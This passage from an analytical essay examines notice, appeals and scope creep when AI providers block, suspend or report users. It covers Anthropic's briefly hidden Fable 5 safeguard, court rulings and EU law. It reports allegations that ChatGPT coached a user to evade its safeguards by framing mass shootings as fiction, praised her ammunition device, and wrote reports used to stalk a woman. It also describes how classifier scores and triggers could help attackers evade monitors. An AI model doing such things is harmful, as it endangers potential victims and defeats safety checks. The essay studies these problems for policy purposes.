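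The comparison is too kind to the provider in one respect, because Poddar's psychologist did not help him plan anything. *Mother Jones*, in articles described by The Canadian Press, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made on a 3D printer and suggested improvements. If the reports match the logs, ChatGPT's own advice may be part of the reason her messages looked less credible to a reviewer. A court could then hold OpenAI liable for the help its product gave, without deciding whether an AI company has to call the police.

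## Telling people they have been blocked, and why

A provider can tell a user three things about an intervention: that it happened, which rule was applied, and what evidence triggered it. Fable 5 blocked a disease modeller for writing "Hello". If the modeller knows about the block, they can switch to another model or ask for a review. If they also know that it came from the biology safeguard, they can judge whether the rule covers their work, and object if they think the rule is a bad one. But they still wouldn't know why a greeting triggered a biology safeguard. If the classifier reacted to a file saved from an earlier chat, the modeller has to know that before they can remove the file or explain it.

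The same details can help an attacker get past the monitor, for example by rewriting the sentence that triggered a block. Providers therefore have a reason to say little, and in June 2026 Anthropic used a version of that reason to justify not telling users at all.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Fable 5's safeguard against frontier AI development was at first hidden from users, unlike its classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The safeguard covered requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or software used to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from Anthropic's system card, a document about the model's safety: Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

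Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal computations while it was answering, or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard targeted requests rather than named users, so a student who asked the same question as a rival company could get the same weakened answer.

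Anthropic's revised system card explains that the company restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The company was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and criticizes the hidden one more harshly.

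Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. Its apps now handle these requests with a visible fallback, just as they handle flagged biology questions. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal labelled with the category of reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

### Does hiding a safeguard make it narrower?

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to make it robust, which takes time. It can target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff", but it did not say the reasoning was false.

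Part of the reasoning is sound. If users can see whether the classifier fired on each request, an attacker can keep rewording a question until it gets through. The provider then has to block similar wordings too, and so blocks more harmless requests. An attacker who can't see the classifier fire doesn't know when to stop rewording. This fits Anthropic's warning, when it made the safeguard visible, that users might experience more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

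But attackers can still see how good the answers are. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks, and 60% when weakened (these figures are invented). A rival lab could submit 80 tasks that look like frontier AI work and 80 equally hard tasks that don't, and would usually detect a gap that large. This takes much longer than reading a notice, so secrecy does provide some protection. However, a lab that can afford to train a frontier model can afford 160 test tasks, and the system card had described what to look for. The secrecy worked best against people who weren't trying to evade anything, such as a student who gets one disappointing answer and has no practical way to find out why.

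Hiding the safeguard also made the claim of "very few false positives" hard to check. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard would affect 300 requests in every million, of which perhaps 10 or 250 would be mistakes. In its announcement, reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags because the reports help it tune its classifiers. Users could not have reported mistakes by a safeguard they couldn't see. Anthropic's staff could have audited a sample, but without hearing from the people who wrote the requests.

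Hiding the safeguard also makes each mistake more harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback notice loses the better model for one question, but one who sees nothing may build a week's work on the weakened answer, or abandon a good idea because the code didn't run. If hiding the safeguard cut the number of mistakes to a tenth but made each one 20 times as harmful, the total harm would double. People the safeguard never affected also have to wonder whether a poor answer about machine learning was deliberate.

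The remaining justification is speed. Anthropic promised to start showing the fallback within the same week, so making it visible from the start would apparently have delayed the release by only days, provided the company accepted more false positives. False positives do hurt users, but when the fallback is visible, the affected users can at least see it and complain.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the rule, even in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Willison welcomed the new notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. People can object to the rule itself only if they know what it is, and such objections matter here because a company has an obvious commercial interest in restricting its rivals' research.

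### Secret evidence in court

Governments often have a better reason for secrecy than Anthropic had, because disclosing evidence about a suspected terrorist may expose an informant. Courts have still required governments to disclose something.

#### The no-fly list

The American no-fly list bars suspected terrorists from flights that cross US airspace. In April 2010 Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran who had been living in Egypt, tried to fly home with his family but could not board. FBI agents later told him he was on the list. Because he couldn't get to medical evaluations in the United States, his disability benefits fell from $899 a month to nothing. He and 12 other Americans applied to the government's redress programme, which sent them letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Travellers could sometimes then go to court, but the government would show its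 evidence only to the judge.

The US District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) held that this procedure violated due process. The court reasoned that travellers who knew they were on the list could decide sensibly whether to appeal, and that those who also knew the reasons could correct "simple factual errors", perhaps with an easy explanation.

Notice mattered even more because the government generally needed only reasonable suspicion to put someone on its wider terrorism watch list, from which it draws the no-fly list. A person is more likely to have a good answer to a decision that requires less evidence. The court pointed to the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom an official nominated to the no-fly list by mistake in 2004. The government soon took her off the list, but it did not discover the original error until 2013, and the error kept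 causing her trouble. A judge's review could not reliably catch such errors, because the judge saw the same one-sided file.

The court did not make the government reveal classified evidence. Officials could write an unclassified summary of their reasons, or show the classified reasons to a lawyer with security clearance. They could withhold both if disclosure was too dangerous, but they had to decide this case by case, and a court had to be able to review the decision. In its *Opinion and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Oregon found that the government's revised procedures satisfied most of these requirements in principle. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court upheld the revised procedures, although the government still kept some of its reasons and evidence secret.

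#### The gist of the case

British courts faced the same problem with control orders, the restrictions on terrorism suspects that Ferzan discusses. The government could show its secret evidence to a special advocate, a lawyer appointed to represent the suspect's interests, but the advocate could not normally speak to the suspect after seeing it. The government told one man, known as AE, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training. These allegations were so general that he could do little except deny them.

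In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. It was following a recent judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which gave the example of a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if he hears only general assertions, and the decision depends on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

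Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European judgment bound Britain. He thought that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, so disclosure would rarely change anything. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, had some sympathy with that view. But he pointed out that a reasonable suspicion can rest on a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up, and that judges cannot always tell when it does. His point applies strongly to AI monitors, since most of the people they flag for rare harms may be harmless.

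The House of Lords limited this requirement to consequences about as severe as a control order. Two years later, in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court declined to extend it to an employment discrimination claim. A blocked question is far less severe than a control order, and most suspensions probably are too.

The training camp example is still a good guide to writing notices. "You violated our usage policy" is about as unhelpful as "jihadi pedigree". A notice such as "Your messages on 3 and 4 May asked how to make a virus spread more easily" gives the user a specific claim to answer without showing an attacker how the classifier works.

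### What European law requires of companies

Those judgments restrain governments. In the European Union, two laws can also require a private company to explain itself.

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If such a service restricts a user because something they provided is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give them a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to cover:

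1. what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
2. the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
3. any use of automated tools to detect the content or make the decision;
4. the law or contract term the company relies on, and why the content breaks it;
5. how the user can challenge the decision.

Article 17 in effect requires that the user get all three disclosures by the time the restriction starts. Where it applies, OpenAI's policy that it "may" give reasons is not enough.

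It is unclear whether Article 17 applies to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, describing it as a "hybrid service", according to Slaughter and May, a law firm. From January 2027 OpenAI will have extra duties, including yearly assessments of the risks ChatGPT poses to fundamental rights and public security. But Article 17 covers only hosting services, and the Act is unclear on whether search engines count as hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that they do, and that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores users' inputs and the custom versions of the chatbot that users create. Joan Barata, a legal scholar quoted by Tech Policy Press before the designation, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the Act's main categories.

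Lorente and Gardhouse seem to have the better argument about saved chats, which a company plainly stores for its users. But Article 17 covers only certain restrictions, such as suspending an account. Refusing to answer a single question is hard to count as one, because the user's message remains in the chat and the company has only declined to reply. A fallback might count as a partial suspension of the service, but that reading is strained.

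Article 17 applies when the user's content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. A provider might suspend someone purely because its monitor predicts violence, without claiming that any message broke a rule. It could then argue that it owes no statement of reasons, even though such suspensions are its most speculative decisions.

#### Explaining an automated decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to covering predictions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit company told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested her credit was good.

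The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which data the company had used and how, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

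A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling. A provider that wants to withhold its monitor's rules as trade secrets would have to do the same.

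The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. One blocked question is unlikely to qualify, but an automatic suspension that stops someone from working might. A decision may still be covered if a human reviews it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A provider whose reviewers approve nearly every ban the monitor proposes is likely to face a similar argument.

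The explanation the court suggested is riskier for a safety monitor than for a lender. A lender can say "We would have accepted you if your income had been €200 higher", which helps an honest borrower and does little harm. But an attacker who is told "We would have answered if you had left out the question about temperature" learns exactly what to leave out. EU countries can pass laws that limit the right to an explanation for purposes such as preventing crime, but a company cannot create that exception for itself.

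### What a provider can safely disclose

How much a disclosure helps an evader depends on how precise it is and how cheaply the evader can get another one. A suitable default might look like this:

| | Blocked request or fallback | Suspended account | Referral to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | At once | At once | Once notice no longer endangers anyone or the investigation |
| Which rule | A specific category | The exact rule | With the delayed notice |
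| Which evidence | Whether it was the message, a file or saved material | The messages, by date or quotation | The messages, unless this would expose someone else |
| Score, threshold and detection methods | No | No | No |

Telling users they have been blocked gives attackers some help, as Anthropic said, but attackers can often find out anyway, and honest users need to know. Naming the category of the block reveals little more, because providers already publish lists of what they forbid. The category should be narrower than "biology", though, so that users can tell whether to rephrase the question or give up.

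Identifying the exact words that triggered the classifier is riskier when a provider blocks single requests than when it suspends accounts. An attacker could collect a hundred such explanations in an afternoon and use them to work out what the classifier does and doesn't block. With suspensions, the attacker loses an account for each explanation. Honest users also have much more to lose from a suspension, and they need the detail to appeal. The provider can usually identify the messages without saying which words in them mattered most. If it linked the user to a banned account, it can say so without revealing how it found the link.

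The monitor's scores most need to be kept secret. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.91 to 0.86 after changing one phrase knows that the change helped, even though the monitor still blocked the request. An honest user learns almost nothing from seeing a score of 0.91, but overall error rates are safe to publish.

The main case for delaying all notice is when a provider has referred a user to the police, because telling the user could prompt them to hide a weapon or attack sooner. American wiretap law, which deals with a similar danger, generally requires notice within 90 days after the surveillance order ends, though a judge can postpone it. A provider could likewise set a date for telling the user, and postpone it only if the police give a specific reason. Without a date, the delay could easily become permanent, and someone the police cleared might never learn that the provider had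 reported them.

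## Appeals and hearings

Knowing why a provider suspended an account helps the user only if someone will listen to their objection. American courts use a test from a disability benefits case to decide what kind of hearing a government owes, and when. The test suits private providers' problem well, though it doesn't bind them.

### The Mathews test

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports and told him by letter that his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and let him reply in writing, then stopped the payments. Eldridge could have an oral hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped the payments.

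In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake, meaning how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so losing them usually causes less hardship than losing welfare payments. In 1970 it had required a hearing before welfare payments were cut off. It also thought that a hearing would add little, because most disability decisions rest on doctors' written reports. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his house and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. A provider could make the same error by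 judging a suspension by how it affects the average user. It should at least let users explain why their case is urgent.

Roughly, the test favours an extra safeguard when

reduction in the risk of a mistake × harm of a mistake > cost of the safeguard + harm caused by delay

As an invented example, suppose that half of all blocked requests are harmless, each wrongful block costs the user $1, and a human review would cut the share of mistakes to 10%. The review would save 40 cents on average but cost several dollars, so a provider does not need to offer one for every block. A button for reporting wrongful blocks costs almost nothing and helps the provider see where its classifier is failing.

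A month's suspension might cost a user $200. If a half-hour review costs $20 and cuts the share of suspensions that are wrongful from 20% to 5%, it saves users $30 on average, so it is worth holding. The review is worth far more to someone who runs a business through the account. A written exchange will usually be enough because most of the evidence is text, though some users will explain themselves much better by phone.

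A police referral is the most serious step for the user, who may lose their liberty, but a hearing beforehand could warn an attacker. The provider therefore has to reduce mistakes in other ways, such as having a second reviewer read the case and sending the police the whole conversation. If the police make an arrest, the courts take over. In the United States, a judge must normally confirm within 48 hours that the police had probable cause for an arrest without a warrant. The provider's own appeal still matters after an arrest because it may show that reviewers misread the messages. If it does, the provider should tell the police at once, since restoring the account does not withdraw the tip.

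### When the hearing can come afterwards

The Supreme Court has often let officials act first and hold the hearing later. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The Court approved because the public interest was important, the regulators had to act quickly, and the indictment gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days and a decision within another 60. The Court said that the acceptable delay depends on the harm it causes, the reason for it, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong.

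On that reasoning, the less reliable a flag is, the sooner the hearing should follow. A grand jury hears evidence before it indicts anyone, but the monitor in the earlier example flagged about 1,100 harmless users for every dangerous one. A provider that suspends people on such a flag alone could hardly justify making them wait 90 days for a hearing.

A hearing can also come too late to help. New York racing officials suspended John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but not the procedure that followed. The officials could take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, so Barchi might have served the full suspension before they could clear him.

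Few appeals against OpenAI's 24-hour suspensions will finish before the suspension ends. A successful appeal can still help afterward, but only if it clears the user's record, because repeat offenders risk permanent removal. For longer suspensions, a provider could promise a decision within two or three days to limit how long a wrongly suspended user goes without the account.

When nothing is urgent, the provider can hear from the user before acting. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) requires public schools to tell pupils what they are accused of and hear their side before suspending them for up to ten days, unless a pupil is dangerous or disruptive. The conversation may take only minutes. Before suspending an account, a provider could similarly ask the user why they asked a series of questions. Some users would lie, but an honest answer might make an appeal unnecessary.

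### *Doe v. OpenAI*

A fast appeal can still reach the wrong result. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her and that the company had wrongly restored his account. No court has established the facts, and what follows comes mostly from her lawyers. Doe has not had direct access to the man's chat logs, but she knows about his dealings with OpenAI because he blind-copied her on the emails.

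According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), the man was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the belief and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In late August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but soon restored it. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. He then allegedly left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat.

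Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. In April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

#### Two versions of the appeal

Doe's lawyers describe the August appeal in two ways. At the start of the complaint, the automated system closes the man's account, and the next day a human member of the safety team decides this was a mistake. Later in the complaint, he appeals immediately, and OpenAI upholds the ban the same day after "carefully reviewing" the account and tells him it will consider no further appeals. The next day it reverses itself and apologises. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the request for an emergency order, gives the second version and mentions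 no human reviewer. The OpenAI emails the lawyers quote refer to a "team" reviewing the appeal but do not explain the reversal.

OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about the same account within about a day. Put simply, a person overruled a machine, but nobody outside the company knows why. OpenAI should be able to explain what changed.

The lawyers' claim about what the reviewer saw is also doubtful. They say the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but Doe got those titles from a screenshot the man sent around 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversations may have existed in August, but the complaint does not establish that.

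The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, guesses that it refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea asphyxiate their fetuses. One of the man's files concerned a claim of 400 million such asphyxiations a night, which a classifier could conceivably mislabel as mass killing. If so, the reviewer may have been right that the man had broken no rule about weapons, but failed to ask whether he was a danger to anyone. This is speculation, but an appeal that considers only the original flag can miss such a danger.

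#### The danger of restoring access

Appeals correct false positives but also create some new false negatives. In the earlier example of a million users, human review left 100 harmless users and about 8 dangerous ones under restraint. If they all appeal, and the provider grants 90% of the harmless users' appeals and 10% of the dangerous users' appeals, it frees 90 harmless users and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones.

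If restraint always prevents the harm, this is worthwhile only when a missed harm is less than about 110 times as bad as a wrongful restraint. A killing is far more than 110 times as bad. But a suspended user can go elsewhere, so restraint may not prevent the harm. If it prevents only one harm in 100, the threshold rises to about 11,000 times.

For the gravest categories, the provider can make restoration less abrupt. It could require two reviewers to agree, with a third deciding if they don't, and give the restored account more cautious answers for a few months. The reviewer should also read what the user writes during the appeal. In the days after OpenAI restored the man's access, he told its safety team that his case was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers. He also sent a link to one of the reports about Doe. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI treated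 these messages as a routine login problem. They were a good reason to look at his case again, though they didn't prove that he was violent.

#### An order against someone who was not heard

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe said the company had known since November. Press coverage seems to have stopped before the May hearing, so it is unclear whether Kahn extended the order.

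The man was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear him. Volokh sees no First Amendment problem if OpenAI itself chooses to cut someone off, but he thinks a court order to do so raises serious free-speech concerns. He asks whether a court could likewise order Google to close the Gmail account of someone suspected of misusing it. According to Volokh's research assistant, who attended the hearing, OpenAI raised a similar argument and cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from many social media sites.

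The order was much narrower than that law, since it covered one man and one service for about three weeks. Volokh also accepts that the state can restrict the speech of people it has jailed or committed, and that an emergency order like this one may be justifiable. He is more persuasive when he doubts that a court can impose such a restriction in a separate case where the person has no chance to be heard.

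The legal test made the omission easy. As Edelson PC explains in the application, a Californian judge compares the harm to the plaintiff if the order is denied with the harm to the defendant if it is granted, and the man was neither plaintiff nor defendant. Volokh had noted in an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Doe's lawyers discussed the hardship to OpenAI but not the user's speech. OpenAI did mention his speech, but it was being sued for restoring his account and had little reason to fight hard for his access.

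Judges often issue emergency orders without first hearing the person affected, and red flag orders begin this way. The gun owner then gets a hearing within weeks, as a party to the case. Kahn's order also set a hearing date, but only Doe and OpenAI were parties. The court could have told the man about the hearing and, because he had been found unfit to stand trial, appointed someone to represent him.

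#### What possible victims are owed

Doe had a stake in the August appeal, but by her account OpenAI never told her about it, and she learned of it only from emails the man copied to her. The *Mathews* factors weigh the interest of the person restrained against the government's, so a possible victim like Doe counts only as part of the public. By contrast, the Crime Victims' Rights Act of 2004 gives victims in federal criminal cases the right to timely notice of the accused's release and the right to be reasonably heard at public hearings about it, but they cannot veto the release.

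A possible victim may also know things the provider cannot. OpenAI could see that ChatGPT had written reports about Doe, but only people outside the company knew where the user was sending them. Doe's November report should have reached someone who could reopen the August decision. A provider could attach reports from possible victims to the user's account, require reviewers to read them before restoring access, and tell the people who made them whether it had acted.

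Reports can be malicious, and a stalker might report his victim's account to cut her off. The provider should therefore treat a report as evidence and let the user respond to it, without naming the reporter if that would put them in danger. Handing over the full chat logs, as Kahn ordered, is a much bigger step. The logs may contain a threat that Doe needs to know about, but also months of a mentally ill man's private thoughts. An independent person could have read them first and passed on only what concerned her safety.

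### Appeals on the largest services

The biggest technology companies close so many accounts that small faults in their appeals processes affect thousands of people. Most recent cases involve ordinary rule-breaking or suspected hacking, but the appeals processes fail in ways that could equally affect people suspected of planning violence.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out any further review. More than 60,000 users have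 signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. If the figures are right, they are a good argument for using AI to make the first decision but a weaker one for using it on appeal, because a similar model may repeat the original error. For example, if human staff wrongly banned 1,000 people and independent appeals reversed 80% of those bans, 200 people would stay banned. If AI wrongly banned only 870 people but appeals decided by AI reversed 20% of those bans, 696 would stay banned.

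Reviewers cannot find some mistakes by rereading the account's content. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. A reviewer who looked only for forbidden images might have applied the rule correctly and still upheld a ban on the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees, but got her accounts back only after the *Times* intervened.

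#### Discord cleared people but left them banned

The chat service Discord compares images with known harmful material, and is supposed to pause a user's uploads while staff check a match. A bug banned users instead, and they stayed banned even after staff had correctly cleared them. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes a company statement that the bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026, plus another 200 over one weekend in July.

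The 200 users had posted images with grids, such as chessboards. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord says it has restored every affected account, but a note that users added to the company's post disputes this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

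Discord's review failed even though the staff judged the images correctly. Nobody had checked that their decisions took effect. A daily count of accounts still closed after reviewers had cleared them would probably have exposed the bug in May. Complaints got Discord's attention only when many people lost accounts over a single weekend.

#### Google restored an account within a day

On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Millions of people saw the post. A Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and Noah had the account back within a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, quotes Google calling the suspension "a mistake on our part". Google blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts and said the ban had nothing to do with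 his use of AI.

A Google account may hold someone's email, photographs, files and the means of resetting their other passwords, so wrongly suspending it can do far more damage than cutting off access to a chatbot. Google says that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. This is a sensible limit, and it reduces the private interest at stake under *Mathews*. Google also plans to let more users recover accounts by text message. That would help people like Noah, whose identity was in question, but not someone whom a monitor suspected of planning a crime. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form and cannot contact a Google employee directly.

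### The right to appeal in the European Union

European law gives some of these users a right to have staff involved in their appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a decision to remove content, suspend an account or restrict the user in certain other ways. The platform must handle complaints promptly and fairly, and reverse its decision if the complaint justifies it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". If AI alone rejected Hanson's appeal in Portugal, Meta probably broke that rule.

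Article 20 also lets people who report illegal content appeal if the platform decides to leave it up. A person in Doe's position could use this right against a social network that refused to remove her stalker's posts.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision is not binding, but the platform must engage in good faith.

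Platforms lose many of these disputes. In early 2026 the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions since 2024, about 30% of the 165 million that users had challenged internally. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

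Much of this may not apply to chatbots. Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and ChatGPT does not do that with private conversations. A shared catalogue of custom chatbots is closer to such a platform. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its catalogue and its forum, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify which ones. Article 20, like the duty to give a statement of reasons, applies only when the provider claims that content is illegal or breaks its terms, so it may not cover a suspension based only on predicted violence.

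#### GDPR Article 22

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of significant, solely automated decisions and, under Article 22, a right not to be subject to them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

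The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a human approve whatever the machine recommends, but the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores made this harder. After a bank refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court rejected this argument because it would have left her with no effective remedy, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

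The ruling almost exactly fits a provider that buys risk scores from another company, but it fits less well when the monitor and the reviewer belong to the same provider. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered a situation similar to the second in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic and found that the decisions were automated.

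To satisfy these courts, a reviewer needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the monitor. A provider could show this by recording how often reviewers disagree. If reviewers uphold 99.9% of flags for a rare harm, they are probably not judging the cases.

### Why reversal rates mislead

A reversal rate of 30% or 52% does not mean that platforms get 30% or 52% of their decisions wrong. The people who appeal are not a random sample, and appeal reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a provider suspends 10,000 accounts, 2,000 of them wrongly:

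| | Wrongly suspended | Rightly suspended | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspended | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeal | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Get the account back | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The provider reverses 50% of the decisions that users appeal, which amounts to 5% of all its decisions, but 20% of its decisions are wrong. The provider and its critics will quote different reversal rates, 5% and 50% respectively. If twice as many rightly suspended users appeal next year, the reversal rate on appeal will fall to 37%, even though the monitor's accuracy hasn't changed.

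The same argument came up in *Mathews*, where the parties put the reversal rate for disability decisions anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Supreme Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new medical evidence on appeal. A reversal did not always mean the first decision had been unreasonable on the evidence then available. Likewise, a provider that restores a novelist's account after reading the manuscript may have learned something the monitor could not have known.

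A low reversal rate can be a bad sign, because a provider that rejects every appeal has a rate of zero, and one that makes appealing difficult will hear from fewer of the people it wronged. The independent bodies' figures are also distorted. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that it had overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions. These included default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when a platform does not hand over the disputed content.

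Reversal rates also count every restored account as a mistake by the monitor. OpenAI's records presumably list the August 2025 ban in *Doe* as an error corrected on appeal, but if Doe is right, the ban was sound and the reversal was the error. To find out which stage fails more often, a provider would need fresh reviewers to reexamine a random sample of all suspensions, including those never appealed and those already overturned.

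## How preventive powers spread to new uses

Scope creep is the extension of a preventive power beyond the harms, people or purposes that justified it. A monitor built to catch bomb-makers may start flagging tax fraud. A rule for adults who threaten violence may spread to teenagers who have threatened nobody. Messages that a provider collected to prevent a shooting may end up with an immigration office. An appeal can correct a wrongful suspension, but it can't stop the provider from later adding new grounds for suspension.

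Using data for a new purpose can do harm even when the monitor flags no additional people. In 2020 Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Solving murders is a good purpose, but people had agreed to share their data for contact tracing. After an outcry, Parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

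### Why a monitor is easy to extend

Most of a monitor's cost is upfront, so extending it to new harms is relatively inexpensive. Suppose a provider spends $10 million building a monitor for biological weapons, and each further category costs $50,000. Later categories need to be worth only $50,000 to the provider, rather than $10 million, so it can justify monitoring for much less serious harms. If the monitor is a language model, a new category may need little more than a paragraph of instructions and some testing. The burden each category places on users does not fall in the same way. If each category wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, and the errors are independent, ten categories wrongly flag nearly 10% of them.

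Publicised failures lead organisations to lower their thresholds for intervening, as OpenAI did with its criteria for referrals after Tumbler Ridge. The lower thresholds tend to last, because whoever raises them again will take the blame for the next attack.

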